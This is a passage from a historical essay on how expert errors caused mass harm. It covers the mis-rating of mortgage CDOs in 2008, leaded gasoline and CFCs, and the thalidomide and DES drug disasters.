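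Banks then repackaged the lower tranches into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debts cut into ranked tranches in the same way. In an ABS CDO, the pool consists of tranches of asset-backed securities (ABS), which by the mid-2000s mostly meant subprime mortgage bonds. A typical ABS CDO held 90 to 100 tranches from different mortgage pools. Most of these tranches had the modest grade of BBB, yet the agencies rated most of the resulting CDO AAA.

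The justification for giving AAA ratings to securities built from BBB tranches was that BBB tranches from different pools would not all fail together. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 percent chance of default over five years. The middle tranche of each pool just earned the lowest investment-grade rating. When they put the 40 middle tranches into a new collateralized debt obligation (CDO), even its middle tranche qualified as AAA. To get this result, they had to assume that defaults in one pool were unrelated to defaults in another.

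An AAA grade was valuable in itself because many funds could not buy anything below a minimum rating, and regulators let banks hold much less capital against highly rated securities. According to Fitch, about 60 percent of structured finance products worldwide had the top grade in 2007, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds.

### The correlation error

Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) gives the example of a bank that pools five mortgages, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and sells a tranche that loses money only if all five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 3.2 million. If the mortgages are perfectly linked, so that all of them default whenever one does, the chance is 5 percent, or 1 in 20. The tranche is then 160,000 times as likely to lose money, although each mortgage's chance of default is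 still 5 percent.

Real mortgages fall between these extremes, but even a weak link between them makes it much more likely that they all default. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of a housing slump, and each mortgage has a 32 percent chance of defaulting in a slump and a 2 percent chance otherwise. Each mortgage's overall chance of default is still 5 percent, so a lender who checked the loans one at a time would notice nothing unusual. But the chance that all five default is now about 1 in 3,000, roughly a thousand times higher than if they were independent.

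Mistakes about the default rate also grow with each round of slicing. In Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010), the economist Alex Tabarrok sliced a pool of 100 mortgages, each with a 5 percent chance of default, into 100 ranked claims. The tenth claim from the bottom fails 2.8 percent of the time. If a bank pools 100 of those claims and slices them again, the tenth claim in the new CDO fails only 0.05 percent of the time. But if the true default rate on the mortgages is 6 percent, the CDO claim fails 24.7 percent of the time. *Find the Mistake*, a reply on the blog Angry Bear, objected that Tabarrok's calculations are correct only if the mortgages are uncorrelated, an assumption he had not stated.

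The rating agencies knew that defaults could be linked. To allow for it they used a Gaussian copula, a formula that turns the default probabilities of separate debts into the probability that they default together. David Li, a quantitative analyst, had introduced it to credit markets in 2000. The common version gives each debt a score:

X<sub>i</sub> = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Z<sub>i</sub>

Here M stands for the state of the economy, which all the debts share, and Z<sub>i</sub> for whatever affects debt i alone. Both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A debt defaults if its score falls below a cut-off set by its default probability. For a probability of 5 percent, the cut-off is −1.645. The correlation ρ runs from 0, where the economy makes no difference, to 1, where only the economy matters. In a slump with M = −2, and conditions are that bad or worse about 2 percent of the time, 20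 percent of debts with this cut-off default if ρ is 0.2, and 37 percent if ρ is 0.5. The safety of a top tranche therefore depends heavily on ρ, which nobody can observe directly.

CDO analysts estimated that number from past market data, such as the price of insurance against default on individual BBB tranches. Banks had only been making ABS CDOs since 2000, and house prices had risen across the country for most of that time. A borrower in trouble could usually sell the house or refinance, so defaults mostly reflected individual bad luck. Large numbers of BBB tranches had never failed at once, and the analysts assumed they never would. The formula is also flawed because the link it creates between two debts fades in the most extreme outcomes, which is when a collapse in house prices would tie them together.

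The agencies' division of work made the mistake harder to notice. MacKenzie found that in each agency, one group rated mortgage securities and another rated CDOs. When ABS CDOs appeared, the CDO group took the mortgage group's ratings as given and otherwise analysed ABS CDOs much like any other CDO. ABS CDOs also removed a check on lenders, because they largely replaced the investors who had bought the risky lower tranches of mortgage pools and looked closely at the loans.

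According to Silver, S&P estimated that an AAA-rated CDO had a 0.12 percent chance of failing to pay out over five years, but about 28 percent of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. Foote and colleagues found that, among securities issued in 2006, near the peak of the market, investors lost money on about 90 percent of the AAA-rated ABS CDOs but on fewer than 10 percent of the AAA-rated bonds that came directly from mortgage pools. The agencies' serious error was therefore in rating the CDOs, which were made by pooling and slicing such bonds a second time.

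### How the losses spread

House prices in 20 large American cities fell by more than 30 percent between 2006 and 2011. Banks had often kept the safest-looking tranches of their CDOs. If they had sold all their CDOs to pension funds and other investors who had not borrowed to buy them, the losses would have been painful but scattered. A table in *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) puts write-downs at about $520 billion, of which North American and European banks took about $380 billion.

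The banks had very little capital to absorb losses. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that the investment bank Bear Stearns ended 2007 with $11.8 billion of capital and $383.6 billion of liabilities. A 3 percent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out that capital. It was also borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight, from lenders who could refuse to renew their loans the next morning. They refused in March 2008, and JPMorgan bought the bank with government help. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September.

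Lenders knew that somebody faced huge losses but not who. Foote and colleagues compare the banks to used cars with broken odometers, which buyers avoid because they cannot tell a good one from a bad one. So sound banks had trouble borrowing along with the weak ones. The sociologist Charles Perrow calls this lack of slack between a system's parts tight coupling.

The insurer American International Group (AIG) had guaranteed top CDO tranches for other banks. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran that business, told investors he could not see any reasonable scenario in which it would lose a single dollar. AIG had set aside no reserves for these guarantees. An insurer can cope with house fires because they happen at different times, but one fall in house prices damaged all of these tranches at the same time. AIG's contracts also required it to hand over cash as the tranches lost value. On 16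 September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and the government's total commitment later passed $180 billion.

### What the Commission found

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published its report in January 2011, endorsed only by its six Democratic appointees. They concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed failures of regulation, reckless risk-taking, excessive borrowing and a breakdown in ethics. They also called the rating agencies essential to the collapse, noting as evidence that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. The ratings held up badly, but losses were smaller than that figure suggests, because most AAA bonds backed directly by mortgage pools still paid in full.

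The four Republican appointees dissented. Three of them, Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas, thought the majority blamed too many things and focused too much on American regulation. They pointed out that several European countries with different rules also had housing bubbles and bank failures, and they put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble and on banks that had concentrated their bets on housing. The European comparison is a good argument against any purely American explanation of the boom, though it doesn't explain the mistakes in CDO ratings.

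In his solo dissent, Peter Wallison blamed government housing policy, which he said had led to 27 million subprime and other risky loans, about half of all US mortgages. Foote and colleagues reject this kind of explanation. Federal programmes had encouraged loans with little or no down payment since the 1940s. In Massachusetts, where they had detailed records, the share of buyers who put no money down fell after President Clinton's 1994 campaign to promote home ownership.

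### Bad incentives or bad beliefs?

Critics who stress incentives point out that the banks that issued CDOs paid the agencies to rate them. In 2006 Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from structured products like these, more than it earned from rating corporate bonds. Silver had treated the ratings as a failure of modelling. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, criticized his account in mathbabe's *Nate Silver confuses cause and effect, ends up defending corruption* (2012). She argued that the agencies did not have bad models by accident, and that bankers privately called the products rubbish while selling them.

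Emails released in lawsuits support her claim about some of the people who made CDOs. There is also statistical evidence. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that the direct output of an agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the agency gave. So the agency's staff made the ratings worse by departing from a model that was already too optimistic. The figures don't show whether they did it to please customers or because they trusted their own judgement.

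Foote and colleagues think mistaken beliefs mattered far more. They note that issuers also paid for the ratings on ordinary mortgage bonds, which held up much better, so this arrangement alone cannot explain why the CDO ratings failed. They argue that insiders did not behave like swindlers. Six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 owned companies that made subprime loans. Bear Stearns executives had put their own money into two of the firm's hedge funds that lost heavily on subprime securities in 2007. The biggest winner, the hedge fund manager John Paulson, who made $15 billion, had no experience with mortgages.

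These losses are strong evidence that the banks did not see the crash coming, but weaker evidence that their executives did not, because executives could make money even if their bank failed. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman received about $2.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studied how managers in mortgage securitisation bought and sold their own homes, because their pay at work could not distort this evidence of what they believed. It used public records to trace every home that 400 mid-level managers, mostly drawn from the attendance list of a large industry conference in early 2006, bought or sold between 2000 and 2010. It compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise property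 law. If the managers had known that a crash was coming, they should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more.

| Group | Second homes bought and moves to dearer homes, per 100 homeowners, 2005 | Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 homeowners, 2005 | Return on homes and cash, 2000–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitisation managers | 12.1 | 2.4 | 32.8% |
| Stock analysts | 7.0 | 4.4 | 34.9% |
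| Lawyers | 8.2 | 6.0 | 35.7% |

After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for already owning several homes, the managers still bought significantly more homes than the analysts in 2005. The difference between the managers and the lawyers could have been due to chance. Managers who worked for issuers of mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than those who worked for investors.

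The study is good evidence that the typical manager did not know house prices would crash. It is weaker evidence of what managers thought of the products they sold, because none of them was likely to be a subprime borrower, and a trader can think a CDO is rubbish and still expect his own house to gain value. Cheng and colleagues also could not see the managers' other investments. They note that bad incentives can cause bad beliefs, since people may talk themselves into believing whatever their bonus depends on, and the study's data are not enough to separate the two.

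Foote and colleagues also report that in August 2005 Lehman's analysts estimated losses on subprime loans under five scenarios for house prices. In the worst, which they called "meltdown", prices fell by 5 percent a year and the loans lost 17.1 percent of their value. The eventual loss on loans from that period was about 22 percent, after a larger fall in prices. The analysts understood the danger quite well but gave the meltdown scenario a probability of only 5 percent.

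Even a 5 percent chance of a meltdown was far too high for an AAA rating. Lehman's analysts expected that a meltdown would cause massive losses in all but the highest-rated tranches of subprime deals. The BBB tranches would have failed together, and most ABS CDOs held little else. Anyone who accepted the 5 percent estimate should have given the AAA tranches of those CDOs a similar chance of failing, about 40 times the 0.12 percent that S&P quoted. So optimism about house prices can explain why investors bought subprime bonds, but it cannot fully explain the CDO ratings.

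Mortgage analysts at the Swiss bank UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB tranches, while the bank was issuing ABS CDOs and investing heavily in them. Foote and colleagues do not know why the analysts failed to warn others at the bank, but suggest that people who saw the danger may have gone unheard or had no incentive to speak up.

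## How did expert chemists cause slow worldwide harm with leaded gasoline and CFCs?

The harm from leaded gasoline and CFCs took decades to show and fell mostly on people who had no part in the decisions, whereas the banks of 2008 learned quickly that their models were wrong because they owned many of the bad securities. Thomas Midgley, a mechanical engineer who had moved into chemistry, developed both products for General Motors (GM) under its research chief, Charles Kettering, and each time he solved the problem the company had set him. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, but in 1928 no scientist had the theory or the instruments to predict that CFCs, which seemed to be harmless refrigerants, would damage the upper atmosphere.

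### Why lead went into gasoline

In a gasoline engine, a spark lights the compressed fuel and air, and a flame spreads across the cylinder, squeezing and heating the mixture it has not yet reached. If that mixture explodes by itself, the engine "knocks", loses power and may suffer damage. Knock limits the compression ratio r, the factor by which the piston reduces the gas's volume before the spark. In an ideal engine, the share of heat that becomes work is 1 − r<sup>−0.4</sup>, so raising r from 4 to 8 raises the share from 43 to 56 percent. Real engines are less efficient, but they also gain from higher compression.

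In December 1921 Midgley found that adding about one part in a thousand of tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. The compound breaks up in the hot cylinder and forms fine particles of lead oxide, which remove the reactive fragments that would otherwise cause knock. The lead also fouled valves and spark plugs, so the chemists added a bromine compound that carried it out through the exhaust and into the air.

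Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923, after warnings about its dangers. In October 1922, the chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the US Public Health Service that the lead additive was a serious menace to public health. Early in 1923, Midgley's own lead poisoning forced him to stop work. Sutton writes in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel* that Midgley and his backers insisted the public was in no danger.

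In October 1924 two dozen workers at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, came down with severe lead poisoning while making the gasoline additive. The historian William Kovarik writes in The Conversation that they were disoriented at first, and that many became so violent that others had to put them in straitjackets. Five or six died, depending on the account, and 11 more died at GM and DuPont plants, according to the version of his article on Scroll.in. Cosmos quotes a Bayway supervisor as saying the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard".

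### The 1925 conference

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference on leaded gasoline in Washington for 20 May 1925. The World, a New York newspaper, reported that he was responding to criticism from independent scientists, above all Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale. Henderson had estimated that exhaust would drop 30 tons of lead on Fifth Avenue alone. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, argued that a company might control lead inside a factory but nobody could control it across a country. Frank Howard represented the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the lead additive. He called the additive an "apparent gift of God".

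Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of experts investigated. The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men, including drivers, garage workers and men in two industrial plants. It found no clear case of lead poisoning from leaded gasoline, and in January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban. But it also warned that wider use over a longer time might produce different results, and it asked the government to continue the research, which the government did not do. In 1959, when the industry wanted to put more lead in each gallon, the Public Health Service agreed but regretted that nobody had done the studies the committee recommended.

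The committee's method suited the kind of lead poisoning doctors already recognised, which makes adults visibly ill. It could not have detected a small effect on children's intelligence, because the committee studied no children and leaded gasoline had been on sale for only about two years. The members understood part of this problem, but sales resumed because of their main finding.

In *ETHYL*, a history of the additive, Kovarik (2005) rejects the companies' claim that they had no alternative. Alcohol also prevents knock, and Midgley had driven a car on a blend of gasoline and alcohol in 1921, shortly before he discovered the effect of lead. But a blend needed at least 10 percent alcohol, while lead worked in trace amounts, cost very little and could be patented for profit. Refiners could also improve the gasoline itself, though this was expensive and the best methods came later. Drivers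 and oil companies would have had to pay more for either alternative.

### Kehoe's threshold

With no public research, the main authority on the safety of leaded gasoline was Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati. He became Ethyl's medical adviser in the mid-1920s and later ran a laboratory that the lead, oil and car industries paid for. His work made the factories safer, but for four decades he also told the public and the government that lead from exhaust was harmless.

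Robert Kehoe concluded that lead did no harm below a certain threshold, and that it was up to critics to prove otherwise. In his experiments, volunteers ate or breathed measured amounts of lead, and after a while their bodies excreted about as much as they took in. He also found lead in people in a remote part of Mexico with hardly any cars, and inferred that everyone naturally carries some. Adults rarely showed symptoms below about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, and ordinary Americans had far less.

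Each step had a weakness that a sceptical colleague could have found. A balance between intake and excretion doesn't show that the lead remaining in the body is harmless. The Mexican villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so they were not a natural baseline. A threshold based on visible illness in working men is little evidence of what is safe for children's brains. But few scientists outside the industry had the money or equipment to repeat the measurements, so there were few results to compare with Kehoe's.

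### Patterson's clean laboratory

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology with no special interest in public health. In the 1950s he measured the age of the Earth, about 4.55 billion years, from lead isotopes in meteorites. Lead from the air, dust and glassware kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. He later found much more lead in surface seawater than in deep water, which suggested that the lead had arrived recently.

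In 1965 Patterson published *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*. He estimated how much lead people would take in from uncontaminated food, water and air, and concluded that a typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount. Kehoe had assumed that the typical level was natural. Patterson thought the typical American was already closer to Kehoe's poisoning threshold than to the natural level. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended printing it, expecting other scientists to expose its faults.

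Patterson's 1965 estimate was indirect, and it didn't show that anyone was ill. Much stronger evidence of contamination came in 1969, when he and his colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's snow had risen about 200-fold since 800 BC, fastest after 1940. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported evidence of harm. Among Massachusetts schoolchildren with no symptoms, those with the most lead in their milk teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least.

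The American phase-out began before Needleman published, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers fitted in the 1970s to reduce smog, so new cars needed unleaded fuel. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to cut lead on health grounds, and won the resulting lawsuit in 1976. By 1986 the limit was a tenth of a gram of lead per gallon. By 2000 average blood lead in the United States had fallen by more than 75 percent, according to Type Investigations (2000). Poorer countries took much longer. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded gasoline, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021.

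### How much harm leaded gasoline did

Lanphear and colleagues (2005) combined studies that had followed 1,333 children in several countries from infancy. After adjusting for the mother's IQ, the home and other factors, they found that when blood lead rises from b<sub>1</sub> to b<sub>2</sub>, IQ falls by about

2.7 × ln(b<sub>2</sub>/b<sub>1</sub>)

An increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre lowers IQ by about 3.9 points, and a further increase to 20 lowers it by only 1.9 more. Each microgram therefore does more damage at low levels than at high ones, nearly the opposite of what Kehoe's threshold implied.

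McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) applied this kind of curve to the American population. They used national blood surveys from 1976 onwards and estimated earlier childhood blood lead from the country's use of leaded gasoline. They concluded that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 per person, and nearly six per person for those born in the late 1960s. The total includes lead from paint, pipes and food cans. It also relies on the estimated levels from before 1976 and assumes that the loss is permanent. The link to gasoline is strong, though, because average blood lead in the United States fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980 as refiners used less lead.

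Estimates of deaths vary much more. Type Investigations cites a 1985 EPA study that estimated up to 5,000 Americans a year died of lead-related heart disease before the phase-out. In 2018, another team led by Bruce Lanphear followed more than 14,000 American adults for about 19 years, compared those with more and less lead in their blood, and attributed 256,000 American deaths a year from cardiovascular disease to lead. Worldwide, for 2019, the Global Burden of Disease project attributed about 900,000 deaths to lead, while two World Bank economists, Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, estimated 5.5 million. The project counted mainly the effect of lead on blood pressure. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana used studies like Lanphear's, which include every way lead might damage the heart but may also include some effects of poverty and smoking that the researchers could not remove.

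These figures cover lead from all sources. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reported UNEP's estimate that the end of leaded gasoline prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year, a number with the same uncertainty. Even by the low estimates, leaded gasoline killed far more people than Chernobyl did by any estimate.

### A refrigerant that seemed perfectly safe

Refrigerators in the 1920s used poisonous gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide. Some of these could also burn, and leaks killed people in their homes. GM owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, and in 1928 Kettering asked Midgley for a gas without these dangers. Midgley and his colleagues soon chose dichlorodifluoromethane, CCl<sub>2</sub>F<sub>2</sub>, now known as CFC-12. In 1930 Midgley inhaled a lungful of it in front of an audience of chemists and blew out a candle to show that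 it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

He had tested CFCs for the known dangers of refrigerants, and by that standard they were safer than earlier refrigerants. Manufacturers later also used them in air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foams.

The stability that made CFC-12 safe in a kitchen also let it reach the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up. Most gases that people release don't last long enough to get there. Rain washes some out, and a reactive fragment called hydroxyl destroys many others by pulling off a hydrogen atom. CFC-12 barely dissolves in water and has no hydrogen atom to lose, so it stays in the air for about a century. Winds gradually carry it up to where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break it apart.

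The stratosphere also contains most of the planet's ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. The destruction goes as follows:

1. Ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom off the CFC: CCl<sub>2</sub>F<sub>2</sub> → CClF<sub>2</sub> + Cl
2. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>
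3. A free oxygen atom releases the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

Steps 2 and 3 turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine free to repeat them. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a harmless compound, so a gas that makes up less than a billionth of the air can damage the ozone layer.

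Nobody could have worked out in 1928 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the ozone layer in 1930, and chemists recognised the importance of the catalytic cycles that destroy ozone only around 1970. James Lovelock invented a detector sensitive enough to find CFCs in ordinary air and used it to measure them across the Atlantic in the early 1970s. He wrote in 1973 that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

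### From a prediction to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what happened to the gas Lovelock had measured. In *Nature* in June 1974, they showed that it could break down only in the stratosphere, where it would release chlorine that attacks ozone. They also estimated that CFCs last for 40 to 150 years, so the damage would continue long after people stopped releasing them.

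DuPont, the largest manufacturer, called this an unproven theory and promised in advertisements to stop production if credible evidence showed a danger. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. The scientific case then appeared to weaken. As chemists corrected the reaction rates, the US National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from about 16 percent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. By then DuPont had stopped most of its research on substitutes.

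In May 1985 Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime (October) ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted the drop. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors, and NASA scientists were still checking them.

The forecasts were wrong because experts had modelled reactions between gases and left out those on the solid particles of clouds that form in the extremely cold Antarctic winter. On these particles, the compounds that normally keep chlorine inactive react and release it, and the spring sunlight then frees chlorine atoms all at once. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, explains that a ring of wind called the polar vortex keeps the cold air in place. Molina and Rowland were right about the danger, but they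 had not expected the hole either.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had published the aircraft measurements that linked the ozone hole to chlorine. The treaty at first required rich countries to cut their CFC use only by half, but later amendments required all countries to stop. DuPont began supporting international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A handful of firms made most of the world's supply, CFCs were a small part of their business, and they expected to sell the substitutes. None of this was true of leaded gasoline in the 1920s, when Ethyl had only one product.

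By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year. The Antarctic date may be too early, since The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts recovery in the 2070s.

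Another expert assumption is one reason the ozone layer's recovery is delayed. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its negotiators believed that only about 0.5 percent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that emissions are much higher. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they found that about 3.6 percent leaks, that this use grew 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that recovery will be delayed by about seven years. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and countries agreed in 2016 to cut them too.

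People averted most of the catastrophe that CFCs could have caused. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

### What made the errors hard to see

The Bayway poisonings killed identifiable men within days, newspapers reported the deaths, and the companies changed how they made the additive. Lead from exhaust prompted no such response, because nobody could identify a child whom it had made slightly less intelligent. The damage was visible only in large groups. IQ scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, so a loss of five points for everyone would raise the share of people below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 percent. That would roughly double the number of people with severe difficulties, but no doctor could tell which of them had those difficulties because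 of lead.

By the 1960s everybody had lead in their blood, so researchers also had no unexposed group for comparison. Comparing cities could show differences but not the natural level. Patterson had to look for uncontaminated samples in old ice and the deep ocean.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for so long. CFC-12 lasts about 100 years on average, so a fraction e<sup>−t/100</sup> of it remains after t years, and about two-thirds of what was in the air in 1987 is still there. Weather also changes the size of the ozone hole from year to year, so a single year can't show whether the treaty is working. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA's scientists attribute the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and estimate that it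 would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

The engineers Pinker praises could learn from accidents because the harm was quick and local enough to count. Leaded gasoline and CFCs were used worldwide for decades before anyone could count the harm they did. The people who eventually detected it were mostly studying something else, such as the age of the Earth or the movement of air masses. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that much had depended on luck. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If the industry had built its products on bromine, he said, the world would have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before atmospheric chemists knew enough to explain it.

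## How did approved medicines come to cause mass harm?

Thalidomide, like CFC-12, did very well on the tests its makers chose. Chemie Grünenthal, a family-run West German company, synthesised it in 1954 and hoped to sell it as a safer sedative than barbiturates, which were deadly in overdose. It calmed animals without leaving a hangover, and even huge doses killed hardly any of them. Grünenthal began selling it in West Germany without a prescription in October 1957, under the name Contergan.

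Doctors soon found that thalidomide also relieved morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). The manufacturer, Grünenthal, recommended the drug to pregnant women in its leaflets, although it had not tested the drug on them. The company maintains that its testing met the standards of the time, and exactly which tests it ran is still disputed.

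The first warnings about thalidomide concerned nerve damage. On 31 December 1960 the British Medical Journal printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their hands and feet after months on the drug. German doctors had already noticed the same effect.

The damage to embryos was far worse. A single 50-milligram tablet taken between about 20 and 36 days after conception could harm up to half of them. Many of the children had hands attached almost directly to their shoulders, and others had damaged ears, eyes, hearts or kidneys. As many as 40 percent of the severely affected babies died in infancy.

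Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately identified thalidomide as the cause of the birth defects in 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany that November. Vargesson puts the number of children harmed at more than 10,000. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* gives about 8,000 affected births, plus 5,000 to 7,000 deaths in the womb.

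The link between thalidomide and birth defects took four years to find, partly because the dose that deformed a child only made its mother sleepy, which specialists in birth defects did not expect. A sensible check also misled one German researcher, H. Weicker. He wrote to American hospitals to ask whether they had seen the same deformities, and only a centre in Cincinnati had. Thalidomide was not on sale in the United States, but the William S. Merrell Company, based in Cincinnati, was giving it to doctors for trials. Weicker believed it was on general sale there, so he concluded that it could not be the cause.

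### Why laboratory rodents did not reveal the danger

Mice and rats are largely resistant to the birth defects thalidomide causes, so Grünenthal might have missed the danger even if it had tested the drug on pregnant ones. Some rabbits and most monkeys are sensitive, but testing more species might still have missed it. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* quotes the toxicologist James Schardein, who reviewed later experiments on about 10 strains of rats, 15 of mice and 11 breeds of rabbits, and found that the drug had caused birth defects only occasionally.

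The molecular explanation came half a century later. Cells mark unwanted proteins for destruction by attaching a small tag called ubiquitin, and a protein called cereblon helps select which ones to tag. In 2010 Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and their colleagues in Japan found that thalidomide binds to cereblon. The drug changes the shape of cereblon's surface so that it binds proteins it normally would not, and the cell destroys them.

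In 2018 two research groups found that one of these proteins is SALL4, which controls genes that an embryo needs to build its limbs. People born with one faulty copy of the SALL4 gene have Okihiro syndrome, which doctors have sometimes mistaken for thalidomide damage. Mouse cereblon has a different amino acid at a critical point, which keeps it from binding SALL4 in this way, and mouse SALL4 also differs. Rodents also break the drug down differently. SALL4 may not explain all the damage, since there is good evidence that thalidomide also destroys newly formed blood vessels in the growing limb.

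Researchers could have discovered thalidomide's harm without understanding its chemistry, which no chemist in 1957 could have known. If a tablet taken at the sensitive stage of pregnancy damages up to half of embryos, the records of 20 women who had taken it at that stage might have included as many as ten injured babies. Grünenthal was already recommending the drug to such women but did not collect the records.

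### Why Frances Kelsey said no

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1960. A month later her supervisors gave her Merrell's application to sell thalidomide, because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy for a beginner. Under a 1938 law, the drug would be approved automatically unless the agency objected within 60 days.

In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that the application contained about thirty doctors' reports, many closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Merrell also claimed that the drug had no lethal dose. Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist, remarked that this could be said of no other substance. The FDA's pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed very little of the drug, so their survival at huge doses was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

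Kelsey read Florence's letter in early 1961, after a delay in the post. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen it but had not mentioned it to her. In May she wrote to him that the applicant had to prove the drug safe. With leaded gasoline, by contrast, Robert Kehoe had persuaded a generation of officials that critics had to prove harm.

The nerve damage also led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. If a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult's nerves, nine months might injure a fetus. Doctors had recently learned that newborns could not break down some drugs that adults tolerate, and she had worked on how quinine affects embryos. Merrell's only study of pregnant women covered late pregnancy. *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (KevinMD, 2019) reproduces a memo of 26 September 1961 in which she recorded both this concern and Murray's hope of having the drug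 on sale by Christmas. Two months later, Murray telephoned her with the news from Germany.

Kelsey had no evidence of birth defects, and she later said her objections had been largely theoretical. She was right to refuse, but the outcome also depended on Merrell's carelessness. Had the company sent in good clinical studies in September 1960, the drug might well have been on sale before she saw Florence's letter. Even without approval, Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,200 doctors, but it had named only thirty or forty of them to the FDA. The agency eventually found 17 affected American children and traced ten of the cases to these supplies.

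In October 1962 Congress ended automatic drug approval. Companies now had to show that a drug worked, not only that it was safe, using "adequate and well-controlled studies", and to get consent from the people they tested it on. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses from animals, explains that regulators later also required tests on pregnant animals of two species, normally including a non-rodent.

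### A useless drug that stayed in use

Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen first made in 1938, shows that even a good trial may not change what doctors do. George and Olive Smith, two Harvard physicians, believed that many miscarriages resulted from a shortage of hormones that DES could correct. Their early studies seemed to confirm this, but their comparison groups received no placebo. *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* (Herbst, 2015) reports that their hormone tests were later found not to measure the hormone they thought they were measuring.

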